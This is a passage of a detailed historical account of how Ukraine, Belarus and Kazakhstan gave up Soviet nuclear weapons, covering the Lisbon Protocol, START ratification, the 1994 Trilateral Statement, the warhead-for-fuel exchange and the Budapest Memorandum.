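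In November 2026 Lukashenka told the French magazine Le Point that he did not rule out Russia withdrawing its nuclear-capable missiles from Belarus as part of a settlement over Ukraine, if that helped to bring peace. He said Russia would have to agree. The Russian state outlet Vesti reported the interview in *Лукашенко допустил вывод российского ядерного оружия из Белоруссии* (Кашеварова, 2026).

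## The Lisbon Protocol

The United States and Russia could not carry out START without Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, because inspectors had to visit missiles and bombers in those three countries. But if the three joined the treaty as successors of the Soviet Union, they might seem to have inherited its nuclear status too. On 23 May 1992 the five governments signed a protocol in Lisbon that admitted the three states to START and committed them to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. START took another two and a half years to enter into force, mainly because Ukraine's parliament disputed the terms.

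### The failure of the two-party treaty

In October 1990, nine months before Bush and Gorbachev signed START, a Defense Department lawyer wrote that if the Soviet Union broke up, the effect on the treaty's inspections would be one of the main concerns, whatever rules of succession applied.

The Bush administration still tried to keep START a treaty between two countries. In January 1992 Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, visited Moscow, Kyiv, Minsk and Almaty and proposed that only the Russian parliament ratify START, while the other three states signed separate agreements with Russia to carry it out. According to the US government's commentary on the protocol, FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, the negotiators at one time considered treating the three as "basing countries". By contrast, Bartholomew wanted the new states to share the treaty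 that limited conventional forces in Europe.

All three governments refused because they wanted the same standing as Russia and a vote in their own parliaments. Budjeryn writes that Ukraine was the most insistent, but that even Belarus, which cooperated on every other nuclear question, objected to being left out. The Americans had to take the refusal seriously, because each state could turn away inspectors and obstruct the removal of the missiles.

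Russia also wanted to keep Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan out of START. When the four foreign ministers met on 11 April 1992, Russia's minister, Kozyrev, said he could not see how a country about to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state could be a party to a treaty on nuclear arsenals. His objection was reasonable, since everything START limited belonged to a nuclear force, but it was not quite right. The treaty limited missiles, bombers and launchers, and a state without nuclear weapons could have obligations concerning those.

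### Negotiating the protocol

In his memoir, *The Politics of Diplomacy*, Baker writes that he decided to step in after a CIS summit in March ended without discussing the nuclear question. A group of senior American arms control officials, known as the "Un-Group" because its existence was supposed to be secret, had been working on options. Baker chose a protocol to START that all four states would sign. He told Kozyrev that there was only a "small window" for ratification in Congress in a presidential election year.

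Kozyrev accepted the idea on 16 April. Kravchuk accepted it the next day, with a few comments that he said were not matters of principle, and Shushkevich foresaw no difficulty. Nazarbaev, who was still claiming temporary nuclear status for Kazakhstan, wanted the article on the NPT removed. On 29 April he suggested to Baker "two separate protocols for two separate treaties". Separate protocols would have defeated the American purpose of making the three states' place in START depend on their giving up nuclear weapons.

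Kravchuk's few comments led to eight telephone calls between Baker and Zlenko, the Ukrainian foreign minister, in a single week. Kravchuk did not want to make a legally binding commitment or set a date, because he thought those decisions belonged to the Rada. Ukraine also wanted security guarantees and wanted the weapons eliminated under international control. Baker rejected international control because he thought it would make other countries responsible for removing the weapons. When Zlenko added the words "territorial integrity" to a draft letter, Baker took them as a reference to Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet and struck them out.

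On 4 May Zlenko said that Kravchuk had already signed the letter and would be irritated by any changes. When Kravchuk arrived in Washington, Baker persuaded him in person to present international control as Ukraine's position rather than as a condition. In the final letter, dated 7 May, Kravchuk wrote only that he "should like to note" that elimination ought to take place under such control.

The agreement nearly failed at the end. On his way to Lisbon, Baker hung up on Zlenko for reopening points they had settled. On the afternoon of the signing, he put Zlenko and Kozyrev in a room and told them they could not leave until they had resolved their differences. The five representatives signed that evening in six minutes, without speeches, because the Americans "didn't want a shouting match".

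### What the protocol required

The protocol has a preamble and six short articles. The text is in the State Department's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*.

- **Article I:** Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine take on the Soviet Union's obligations under START, as its successors "in connection with the Treaty".
- **Article II:** The four arrange among themselves how to meet the treaty's limits, allow inspections everywhere on the same terms, and divide the costs.
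- **Article III:** For the purposes of START, "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" means the four states together, and their combined land is one national territory.
- **Article IV:** All four take part in the commission that oversees compliance.
- **Article V:** Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time".
- **Article VI:** Each state ratifies START together with the protocol. The treaty enters into force once all four have exchanged instruments of ratification, the formal documents that confirm it, with the United States.

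According to the American commentary, the words "in connection with the Treaty" meant that Article I did not settle which states inherited the Soviet Union's other rights, obligations and property. Neither Ukraine nor Russia could therefore use Article I to prove whether Ukraine owned the warheads.

Articles II and III treated the four states as one country. The United States could inspect warheads on missiles ten times a year, with all ten visits in one state or spread among the four. Inspectors would write their reports in English and Russian, even in Ukraine. The limits on weapons applied to the four states together, with no quota for each. Under these articles alone, the four could have come down to 6,000 warheads by making nearly all the cuts in Russia.

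Article V has no date because the Ukrainian negotiators said that their government could not promise when an independent parliament would act. Parliamentary independence also made Article VI important, since any one of the four parliaments could hold up the whole treaty.

In the preamble, the parties recalled the CIS members' promise to keep the weapons under "a single unified authority". The American commentary treats this as an acknowledgement that the three states neither owned nor independently controlled the weapons. It is fair evidence that they lacked independent control, but the preamble does not mention ownership, which Ukraine continued to claim. The commentary also argues that Russia's duty to seek the other states' agreement before using the weapons did not give those states "control" in the NPT's sense. This argument is stronger, because the three leaders had no reliable way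 to enforce a refusal.

### The letters to Bush

The protocol did not require the three states to get rid of every missile. START called for reductions but, according to a British defence file summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Pages 155-160 from DEFE 70-2838* (2023), did not specify where they should be made. NPT membership would not have ensured the removal of every missile either, since a non-nuclear member could still host Russian missiles, as Nazarbaev hoped Kazakhstan would.

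The United States therefore insisted that the leaders of the three states promise Bush in writing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within START's seven-year reduction period. An article in the protocol would have been simpler, but the three governments refused to sign one requiring them to give up all their weapons while Russia kept its own. They accepted the same obligation in separate letters.

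| Letter | Promise | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Kravchuk, 7 May 1992 | Eliminate all nuclear weapons in Ukraine | Ukraine would take its security interests into account and stressed its right to control the weapons' non-use |
| Nazarbaev, 19 May 1992 | Eliminate all nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan | None |
| Shushkevich, 20 May 1992 | Eliminate all strategic nuclear arms in Belarus, which had already given up its tactical weapons | Russia had to be ready to receive them, and Belarus would take its security interests into account |

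Shushkevich wrote that Belarus "will be able to assume" its obligations, which sounded tentative. At the signing, the Belarusian delegation confirmed that the phrase meant a binding commitment, and Baker formally stated that the United States was signing on the basis that all three letters were binding. According to the commentary, the references to security interests did not release Ukraine or Belarus from any obligation, though a Ukrainian deputy might well have read Kravchuk's letter differently.

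The letters had two weaknesses. Bush (1992), in *Message to the Senate Transmitting a Protocol*, called their commitments legally binding but said the letters were "not integral parts of" either the protocol or START. A parliament could therefore ratify both without voting on its leader's letter. The commitments would also bind each state only if START was ratified, and the seven-year period would begin only when the treaty entered into force. The Rada could therefore delay both the obligation and the deadline by postponing its vote. Ukraine had agreed at Minsk to an earlier deadline, the end of 1994, but the United States was not a party to that agreement.

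### Rival statements at the signing

Russia and Ukraine interpreted the protocol they had just signed in opposite ways. In a written statement, Kozyrev said that Russia considered Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to be non-nuclear states "at the moment of the signing of the Protocol". In its own note, the Ukrainian government denied that Russia had any special status as a successor. It claimed that Ukraine, as one of the Soviet Union's heirs, had a legitimate right to possess nuclear weapons and was giving up that right voluntarily.

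Belarus did not join the dispute, but Kravchanka, the foreign minister who signed the protocol on its behalf, later took a view closer to Ukraine's. He wrote in his memoirs that the protocol had legally made Belarus a nuclear state for eight months, until it joined the NPT.

The protocol does not define the status of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before they joined the NPT as non-nuclear members, as Article V required. Russia's interpretation, that they were already non-nuclear, fits the NPT better, for the same reasons that Kazakhstan's claim to nuclear status was weak. But that interpretation makes it hard to explain why they had to promise to eliminate nuclear weapons. A Ukrainian analytical report held by the National Security Archive concluded that under the NPT Ukraine was neither a nuclear nor a non-nuclear state.

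The dispute mattered because Ukraine's case for compensation depended on having a claim to the weapons that it could give up. The negotiators did not have to settle the dispute in Lisbon because both governments accepted that the weapons would leave Ukraine.

### American and Russian conditions

Kazakhstan ratified START first, in July 1992. The U.S. Senate approved it on 1 October by 93 votes to 6, according to the Senate's *Roll Call Vote 102nd Congress* (1992). The Senate's resolution gave the three letters and Article V "the same force and effect as the provisions of the Treaty". This made the U.S. interpretation clear but could not bind Ukraine's Rada to it.

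Russia's parliament ratified START on 4 November by 157 votes to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Parliament Ratifies Strategic Arms Pact, 157-1* (1992). The parliament also stipulated that Russia would not exchange instruments of ratification until Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had joined the NPT. The protocol contained no such requirement. In Article V the three states had promised to join but set no date, and Russia now made their joining a condition for bringing START into force.

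The condition put pressure on Ukraine, but it also gave the Rada more bargaining power. As long as Ukraine stayed outside the NPT, Washington and Moscow could not get the cuts they both wanted or move ahead with START II, the treaty on deeper cuts that Bush and Yeltsin signed in January 1993.

### The Rada's ratification of November 1993

Kostenko and Tolubko warned in Washington, two weeks before the Senate's vote, that many Ukrainian deputies were dissatisfied with START and the protocol. Kravchuk submitted both to the Rada in early November 1992, but the deputies postponed the debate indefinitely. After Belarus ratified in February 1993, Ukraine was the only signatory that had not.

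The Rada finally voted on 18 November 1993. It ratified START and the protocol "except Article V", and the Supreme Rada of Ukraine attached thirteen points to its resolution. Besides claiming the warheads as state property, the deputies decided that:

- Article V did not bind Ukraine.
- Ukraine would eliminate 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads, and might eliminate more later by procedures of its own.
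- The nuclear powers had to promise never to use nuclear or conventional forces against Ukraine, to respect its borders and to refrain from economic pressure.
- Other countries had to help pay for disarmament.
- Ukraine had to get back the materials in its warheads or receive their value, including for the tactical weapons it had already given up.

Ukraine would exchange instruments of ratification only after other governments had met these demands on security, money and materials. The deputies left joining the NPT for a later vote.

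The Los Angeles Times (1993) calculated that, under these percentages, Ukraine would remove 63 of its 176 ICBMs and 520 of their 1,240 warheads, leaving 113 missiles and 720 warheads. Kravchuk had asked the deputies to apply the treaty to all the missiles and warheads.

The Rada more likely based these figures on START than on a military plan. It probably applied to Ukraine roughly the same percentage cut that the treaty required of the whole Soviet arsenal, which Budjeryn puts at up to 40 per cent. The deputies who wanted to keep missiles mostly wanted the 46 SS-24s, but retiring 63 of the older SS-19s instead would have removed only 378 warheads. To reach 520 without touching the SS-24s, Ukraine would have had to retire about 87 SS-19s or take warheads off missiles that stayed in service.

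A proportional share was a reasonable idea for a state that considered itself Russia's equal, but it contradicted Kravchuk's letter, which promised to eliminate all the weapons. The Rada left the letter off the list of documents it ratified. The Americans had kept the promise of complete elimination out of the protocol so that the three governments would sign, and the deputies now ratified the protocol without accepting the promise.

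The Russian government called the vote an "outrageous violation" of Ukraine's commitments. Russia's UN ambassador, Vorontsov (1993), attached the government's statement to his *Letter dated 26 November 1993 from the Permanent Representative*. The government argued that the reservations broke Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which forbids reservations that conflict with a treaty's object and purpose. It also suggested that the UN Security Council might have to act.

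Russia's legal argument was strong on Article V, because the American commentary also describes that article as a central part of the bargain. But Russia overstated its case when it accused Ukraine of repudiating "all the obligations" it had accepted, since the Ukrainian deputies had approved substantial cuts and set out what they wanted in return for going further.

Russia also announced that it could no longer service the strategic arms in Ukraine "as it has been doing hitherto", because doing so would now violate the NPT. The wording suggests that the break in servicing reported for early 1992 had been only partial.

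### The change of February 1994

On 14 January 1994 Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed on compensation and security assurances for Ukraine. The Rada voted again on 3 February. Its resolution is attached to *Lettre datée du 7 février 1994*, a letter from Ukraine's representative in Geneva, Sliptchenko (1994).

In this vote, the deputies lifted only the restriction on Article V and told the government to exchange instruments of ratification. They treated the January deal as progress towards their other demands and instructed the government to pursue further agreements in line with those demands. They still described Ukraine as the owner of the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists describes the vote as rescinding the November conditions, which is broader than the resolution itself.

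This was enough for Washington, but Russia's condition still blocked START. The Rada had accepted Ukraine's duty to join the NPT, but Ukraine had not yet joined. Elections then delayed the question for months, and in July Kuchma replaced Kravchuk as president. When Thomas Graham, an American arms control official, went to Kyiv in September to urge Ukraine to join, he found that its leaders had already decided to do so.

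### Joining the NPT as an owner

The Rada approved accession to the NPT on 16 November 1994 by 301 votes to 8. *Ukraine accedes (finally) to NPT; opens way to START reductions*, published in Arms Control Today, attributes the timing to Kuchma's state visit to Washington the following week. Kuchma's ministers could also tell the deputies that Britain, the United States and Russia had promised to sign security assurances. The deputies asked for the assurances in a legally binding document instead of a memorandum, according to The Moscow Times' *West Welcomes Kiev Into Nuclear Treaty*.

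In the accession law, Ukraine kept its claim to own the weapons it was giving up and wrote that the NPT did not fully fit its situation. WISE's *NPT and East Europe*, an anti-nuclear group's summary from the time, describes a narrower claim to nuclear materials, for peaceful use only, and not to the warheads. The first account, which is Budjeryn's, deserves more weight because she cites the law itself.

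Any NPT member may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. In Article 4 of the law, the Rada declared in advance that it would regard the use or threat of force against Ukraine's territory or borders, or economic coercion, as such an event if a nuclear state was responsible. Budjeryn writes that Ukrainian leaders had no illusions about the assurances they were about to receive and included this clause as a hedge.

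Ukraine joined the NPT as a non-nuclear state while claiming to own nuclear weapons, many of which were still on its soil. According to the American commentary of 1992, a state could have nuclear weapons on its soil and still count as non-nuclear, but this reasoning relied partly on Ukraine not owning them. By late 1994 the other governments had little reason to argue about this, because the warheads were already leaving for Russia.

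### START enters into force

The last conditions were met in Budapest on 5 December 1994, at a ceremony described in The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. Clinton, Yeltsin and British Prime Minister John Major signed the security assurances. Kuchma handed over Ukraine's document of accession to the NPT, which satisfied Russia's condition, and the five parties then brought START into force.

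This also started the seven-year period in the letters to Bush, making the deadline 5 December 2001. According to the Arms Control Association, Ukraine eliminated its last strategic delivery vehicle five weeks earlier, on 30 October 2001.

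## Compensation and the removal of the strategic warheads

By August 1993 Russia and Ukraine had agreed in outline that the strategic warheads would go to Russia and that Ukraine would receive reactor fuel in return. They had not agreed on a timetable, and Ukraine still wanted payment for the tactical weapons it had given up in 1992. A summit that September failed over the wording of one sentence. In January 1994 the United States helped the two governments reach a new agreement that set amounts and dates, and the last warheads left Ukraine at the end of May 1996.

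### The Massandra summit

Yeltsin and Kravchuk met at Massandra, in Crimea, on 3 September 1993 and approved the agreements their negotiators had drafted in August on dismantling the warheads and servicing the missiles. Kravchuk also agreed to sell Ukraine's share of the Black Sea Fleet to Russia, and in return Russia would cancel $2.5 billion of Ukraine's energy debt. The two prime ministers signed a confidential protocol that required Ukraine to send "all nuclear munitions of the Strategic Nuclear Forces" to Russia within 24 months of ratifying START.

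Anton Buteyko, Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser, changed the protocol by hand. According to a Russian Foreign Ministry statement that Dubinin quotes in *Russia in Global Affairs*, he crossed out "all" and added "falling under the treaty" after "Strategic Nuclear Forces". A Kyiv newspaper printed a photocopy showing both changes. Russia said that Buteyko had made them after the signing, and it annulled the protocol. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry said he had made them before the signing. Pifer, who was on the American team that later negotiated the settlement, writes in *The Trilateral Process* (2011) that officials from the two countries still disagree about when he made the changes.

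Kravchuk and his officials had claimed that summer that START did not cover the 46 SS-24s. If they were right, a promise to hand over warheads "falling under the treaty" left out 460 of the 1,240 warheads on missiles in Ukraine, or 37 per cent. The claim was weak, because START counted SS-24s towards the Soviet total like any other ICBM. But the treaty did not specify which missiles had to be eliminated, so Ukraine could argue that it was free to make its cuts among the SS-19s. On 21 September Kuchma said that the Massandra agreement covered only the SS-19s. In October Kravchuk said that Ukraine might keep the SS-24s, but six days later he told the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, that reporters had misquoted him.

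On 5 October Ukrainian customs officers stopped two warheads at Buyan railway station, near Kyiv, because the export forms did not confirm that Russia would pay for them. The warheads stayed there for 17 days, according to *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*.

The United States had been content to let Russia and Ukraine settle the matter themselves, but the failure at Massandra persuaded American officials to become more involved. That autumn they also learned that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads, though they had assumed that Russians held the inner ring of security. Pifer writes that Russian officers were surprisingly calm about this, partly because they had served alongside the Ukrainians in the Soviet rocket forces. The Russians had also removed the firing devices from the stored warheads.

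Most of the settlement's basic terms came from Dubinin's talks, including the exchange of warheads for fuel and a transfer lasting about two years. Dubinin believed he could have reached a settlement without the Americans, but Russia still refused to compensate Ukraine for the tactical weapons, and Ukraine would not settle without this compensation.

### The Trilateral Statement

Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement and its annex in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Their negotiators had agreed on most of the text in Washington ten days earlier, but two points remained unsettled. Ukraine was willing to give up every warhead by 1 June 1996 but did not want to announce the date, because many Rada deputies expected the process to take START's full seven years. Russia was willing to cancel some of Ukraine's energy debt in return for the tactical warheads, but feared that other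 former republics would ask for the same if they found out.

American officials suggested putting both promises in private letters. Kravchuk's letter gave the final date. Yeltsin's letter promised compensation for the tactical weapons, in an amount the two governments would settle within four months. Clinton acknowledged both letters. Kravchuk and Yeltsin had second thoughts in the last two days, and Clinton had to dissuade them from reopening the text.

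| Promise | By whom | Deadline | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at least 200 SS-19 and SS-24 warheads to Russia | Ukraine | Ten months | Annex |
| Remove the warheads from all SS-24s | Ukraine | Ten months | Annex |
| Deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium | Russia | Ten months | Annex |
| Pay Russia $60 million in advance for uranium | United States | None | Annex |
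| Send all the other warheads | Ukraine | "The shortest possible time" in public, 1 June 1996 in private | Annex and Kravchuk's letter |
| Compensate Ukraine for the tactical warheads | Russia | Amount within four months | Yeltsin's letter |
| Provide at least $175 million in disarmament aid | United States | None | Statement |

The United States and Russia also promised Ukraine security assurances, which would take effect once it had joined the NPT and START was in force.

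The negotiators avoided another dispute over "all" by naming the SS-24s in the annex. They also set a fixed date instead of a deadline that depended on when the Rada ratified START. The Rada ratified the treaty without its main reservation on 3 February 1994, so Massandra's 24-month deadline would have fallen in February 1996. The later agreement gave Ukraine only about four more months, but it added American money and payment for the tactical weapons.

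### One trainload of warheads

The fuel compensation relied on a separate deal between the United States and Russia. Under a contract signed on the same day as the Trilateral Statement, the United States would buy 500 tons of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from dismantled Soviet warheads over 20 years for about $12 billion. Russia would first dilute it into low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is usable in power stations but not in weapons. Ten tons of HEU make about 310 tons of LEU.

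These figures make it possible to estimate what Ukraine received for one trainload, which usually carried 60 warheads:

1. **Fuel:** The annex paired 200 warheads with 100 tons of LEU, or half a ton for each warhead. Sixty warheads therefore correspond to 30 tons of LEU.
2. **Weapons uranium:** At 31 tons of LEU for each ton of HEU, Russia needed about 0.97 tons of HEU to make 30 tons.
3. **Value:** At the contract price of $24 million for a ton of HEU, this was worth about $23 million.

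These figures are only a rough guide to how much HEU the warheads contained. The annex did not set a rate for later shipments, and the contract price did not include the cost of turning uranium into fuel assemblies. Russia also deducted its costs before calculating how much fuel it owed, so the warheads probably contained more HEU than the figures indicate.

Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy had to start making fuel for Ukraine immediately, but it was short of money and would earn nothing from the uranium it was selling to the United States until it had delivered some. The American government therefore paid $60 million in advance and deducted it from later payments. At the contract price, $60 million would buy 2.5 tons of HEU, enough for about 78 of the first 100 tons of LEU, but the money also had to help pay for transport, dismantling and fuel production.

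According to National Security Archive (2019), the American disarmament aid programme helped pay for this conversion. Under the annex, however, the $60 million was an early payment for uranium rather than aid.

The uranium purchase also gave the United States some influence over Russia. After the two countries agreed in principle on the deal in February 1993, American officials told Russia that the sale could go ahead only if Ukraine received fair compensation for uranium from weapons that had been on its soil.

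### Why the order mattered

Neither Ukraine nor Russia wanted to deliver first. Ukraine had sent away its tactical weapons in 1992 before anyone had agreed to pay for them, and Russian officials had watched a Ukrainian adviser alter the Massandra protocol. Ukraine would have lost its main means of making Russia pay if it had sent all the warheads at once, and it might have kept the SS-24s anyway if Russia had delivered all the fuel first.

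The presidents therefore agreed to exchange warheads and fuel at the same time. In February 1994 Russian and Ukrainian officials drew up monthly schedules for both. Ukraine risked only about 3 per cent of its strategic warheads on a single trainload, and Russia could withhold fuel if the trains stopped.

The SS-24s needed a different solution, because Russia and the United States wanted them out of use early and many Ukrainian politicians wanted to give them up last. In June 1993 the American defence secretary, Les Aspin, had suggested removing their warheads and storing them in Ukraine for a time. Removing the warheads would prevent a quick launch but leave Ukraine with the warheads to bargain over. Ukraine started removing them before the three presidents signed anything, and in December it said that 200 SS-24 warheads would stay in the country until the governments had agreed on compensation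 and security.

Several different groups checked that the promises were kept:

- **Warheads:** Russia could count them when the trains arrived. Under the annex, Ukrainian representatives would monitor the dismantling.
- **Fuel:** Ukraine could count the fuel assemblies delivered to its power stations. In September 1994 it also signed an agreement that let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its civilian nuclear activities.
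- **Missiles and silos:** American inspectors could visit them under START once the treaty entered into force in December 1994.

American officials did not watch Russia dismantle the warheads. Pifer writes that Russian experts did not want to discuss the details in front of the Americans, which gave Russia a reason to settle the monitoring arrangements with Ukraine alone. The Russian military regarded even Ukrainian access as almost unprecedented. For Ukraine, this access was a large improvement on 1992, at least on paper, since its monitors were supposed to confirm that Russia had dismantled the warheads and would not reuse them.

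### The trains

The first 60 warheads reached Russia in early March 1994, but the exchange almost broke down within weeks. Ukraine delayed the second train because the Russian press had published its departure time and location. Russia's gas company, Gazprom, then threatened to cut supplies to Ukraine by three-quarters over unpaid bills, and Kravchuk warned that Ukraine could not carry out its nuclear commitments if its factories stopped for lack of gas.

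On 21 March the Ukrainian defence minister, Vitaliy Radetsky, complained that Ukraine had sent 120 warheads and received no fuel, and said that it would reconsider the timetable if this continued. The head of Ukraine's atomic energy committee said that Russia would send fuel once the United States paid the promised $60 million. The first fuel arrived in early April, and Ukraine announced that it would send another 60 warheads. The exchange worked as intended because Ukraine could stop shipments after two trains and still have more than 1,700 warheads to bargain with.

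| Date | Warheads sent so far |
|---|---|
| Early March 1994 | 60 |
| 21 March 1994 | 120 |
| Early May 1994 | 180 |
| Late June 1994 | 240 |
| Early August 1994 | 300 |
| Early October 1994 | 360 |
| Mid-November 1994 | About 400 |
| 31 May 1996 | All |

By the ten-month deadline in mid-November 1994, Ukraine had sent about twice as many warheads as the annex required. It had also removed the warheads from all its SS-24 missiles, though only just in time. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* lists 17 missiles without warheads in December 1993, 30 in March 1994, 37 in September and all 46 by mid-November. The Russian atomic energy minister said in mid-December that Russia had delivered 102 tons of fuel, so it had also met its target, perhaps a few weeks late.

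Rail shipments of warheads must have sped up after November 1994. Ukraine had sent about 47 a month since March, but if it started with about 1,840, it then had to send nearly 80 a month to finish on time.

Ukrainian officials kept the June 1996 deadline for removing the warheads secret. In May 1994 Valeriy Shmarov, the deputy prime minister who had negotiated it, said publicly that the last warhead would leave "no later than 1997".

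In May 1996 a disagreement over how much debt Russia should cancel for the tactical weapons threatened to stop the last shipments, but the two governments resolved it. The last two trains left on 31 May. The Arms Control Association dates the final transfer to 1 June, probably because it counts the arrival or the official announcement. Dubinin puts the total at about 2,000 strategic warheads, or 5,000 in almost 100 trains including the tactical weapons.

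### American disarmament aid

After sending the warheads to Russia, Ukraine still had missiles, silos, bombers and toxic rocket fuel. The United States helped pay to get rid of them through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, often called Nunn-Lugar after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who created it in 1991.

At first the United States would not give Ukraine this money until the Rada had ratified the Lisbon Protocol and approved joining the NPT. In June 1993 it relaxed the condition and offered to start providing the money once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. The two governments signed the main aid agreement that October. In a joint statement of March 1994, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), the United States listed $177 million already committed and said it intended to provide another $175 million.

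By June 1994 the United States had set aside $185 million of this to eliminate the 176 missile silos, or just over $1 million each. Other money went towards protecting warheads and converting arms factories to civilian work. One project paired the missile guidance firm Khartron with the American company Westinghouse to make control systems for power stations. The United States also supplied fuel, tyres, jeeps and batteries for the convoys that took warheads from Pervomaysk to the trains.

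The aid arrived slowly. On 1 August 1994 Kuchma told US Vice-President Al Gore that Ukraine had received only about $6 million of the promised $350 million. Two days later an American official said that $277 million was already committed to projects in Ukraine. Both could be true, because Kuchma was counting what had arrived, while the American figure included work that had barely started. Most of the money went through contracts with American companies, which took time to arrange. In the programme's first years the Pentagon also had to take the money from its other budgets, and in September 1993 it lost the authority to spend $212 million that it had not committed in time.

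Ukraine therefore paid for most of the early work itself. In September 1994 Shmarov, by then defence minister, threatened to suspend the shipments because of this, but they continued.

### The missiles, silos and bombers

Kuchma told missile troops at Pervomaysk on 2 August 1994 that he had not favoured the Trilateral Statement when Kravchuk signed it, but that Ukraine would keep its promises. He also spoke of keeping the SS-24s with conventional warheads. Ukraine could have done this and still sent the nuclear warheads to Russia, but it would have violated the annex, in which Ukraine also promised to eliminate its "strategic offensive arms", meaning missiles, silos and bombers.

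It is also unclear what Kuchma wanted the missiles for. An SS-24 with conventional explosives would have been an expensive way to attack a distant target, and its minimum range ruled out nearby ones. Shortly before taking office, he said in an interview that Ukraine's missiles were past their shelf life and that "the quicker Ukraine gets rid of these rockets, the better". He may have been trying to preserve work for the factory he used to run, or to keep something to bargain with while American aid was late.

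Ukraine eliminated the last of the silos in October 2001. It destroyed most of the SS-19s and sold some to Russia, which START allowed. The SS-24s took longer because they used solid fuel, which is hard to remove safely. Ukraine had separated the missiles into stages, but Pifer reported in 2011 that it had not finished disposing of them.

Ukraine had hoped to sell its heavy bombers to Russia, but the two sides were far apart on price. According to a Russian defence ministry source, in August 1994 Ukraine wanted $3 billion for 41 aircraft, while Russian experts valued them at 217 billion roubles, roughly $100 million at the time. Ukraine's bargaining position was weak because many aircrews had left for Russia and the bombers were hard to maintain. Ukraine eventually cut up most of the bombers with American help, and in 1999 it agreed to transfer some of the remaining ones to Russia.

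### Was Ukraine underpaid?

Many Ukrainian politicians criticized the Trilateral Statement. When the Rada met on 20 January 1994, one deputy called for Kravchuk's impeachment. Another, Valeriy Ivasiuk, asked whether Ukrainians were ready to give up their weapons "for no money and no security guarantees". A third called the Statement "Ukraine's Munich Agreement", after the 1938 deal that let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia.

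Their complaint was strongest on the cost of disarmament. Ukraine had asked for $2.8 billion, and the United States had promised about an eighth of that. Ukraine's estimates were probably too high. Shmarov said his own, even larger figure used world prices, and labour in Ukraine was much cheaper. But Ukraine still had to pay for much of the work while its economy was collapsing.

The payment for uranium looks fairer. Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament*, a report from the day of the signing, gave Ukraine's likely share as $1 billion. In February 1994 the United States reportedly planned to buy another 50 tons of HEU from the weapons in Ukraine, which would be worth $1.2 billion at the contract price, before deducting Russia's costs. Russia was also due to cancel about $500 million of Ukraine's debt in return for the tactical weapons. This was valuable to Ukraine because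 Gazprom was using unpaid bills to threaten its gas supply, although American officials had pointed out that Russia was unlikely to collect the debt.

Ukraine received reactor fuel for the uranium in the warheads but no payment for their military value. It could not have used the warheads in their existing condition. The uranium was the only part that could be sold legally, and Ukraine could hardly have sold it without Russia's help. Those who think the warheads could have protected Ukraine will still consider any amount of fuel too little, because it did not compensate for that protection.

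The agreement also gave Ukraine part of what it had claimed as an owner. The presidents recognised "the importance of compensation to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus" for the HEU in warheads on their territory, and Yeltsin agreed to pay for tactical weapons that Russia already had. Kravchuk (1994), in *Letter of President L. Kravchuk to Speaker of the Verkhovna Rada*, presented the talks as a way to carry out the Rada's November 1993 resolution, in which deputies had demanded this payment.

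The presidents promised Ukraine compensation without saying that it owned the warheads. They also promised compensation to Belarus, which had never claimed to own the strategic weapons on its territory, so payment seems to have depended on where the warheads were rather than who owned them. American officials had similarly avoided the question of ownership while insisting that Ukraine was entitled to the uranium's value. The promise of compensation satisfied Kravchuk's version of the ownership claim but not Kostenko's.

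Russia's worry about setting a precedent was justified. Three days after the signing, an adviser to Shushkevich said Belarus wanted $500 million for its tactical weapons. By March, Kazakhstan had stopped sending missiles to Russia and would not resume until the two countries agreed on a price for the uranium.

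## The Budapest Memorandum

Besides reactor fuel and disarmament aid, Ukraine received promises about its security in the Budapest Memorandum. Kuchma, Clinton, Yeltsin and Major signed it on 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT. Russia broke most of these promises when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Britain and the United States, which had never promised to fight for Ukraine, have sent it weapons and money.

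### The six paragraphs

The memorandum has a short preamble and six numbered paragraphs. In the first five, Russia, Britain and the United States "reaffirm" promises they had made elsewhere. The full text is in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994).

1. **Borders:** The three powers will respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders. This repeats the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 declaration on European security that lawyers generally regard as political.
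2. **Force:** They will not threaten or use force against Ukraine's territory or independence, and will never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or as the UN Charter otherwise allows. The Charter already forbids such attacks, so this rule binds Russia whatever the status of the memorandum.
3. **Economic coercion:** They will not use economic pressure to make Ukraine subordinate its sovereign rights to their interests. This also comes from the Helsinki Final Act.
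4. **Security Council action:** They will seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if it suffers or faces aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". Nuclear powers had offered the same help to non-nuclear members of the NPT in general.
5. **Nuclear weapons:** They will not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacks them or their allies together with another nuclear state. This, too, was a general promise to non-nuclear members.
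6. **Consultation:** All four states will consult if a question arises about these commitments.

The promise to consult was the memorandum's only new commitment, and it is the only remedy if one of the powers violates Ukraine's borders, uses force or applies economic pressure. The signatories set no deadline for consultations and did not state what they should achieve. *The Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994* (Grant, 2014) compares the promise with a 1960 treaty in which Cyprus's guarantors promised to consult if anyone breached it. That promise did little good at any stage of the long crisis there.

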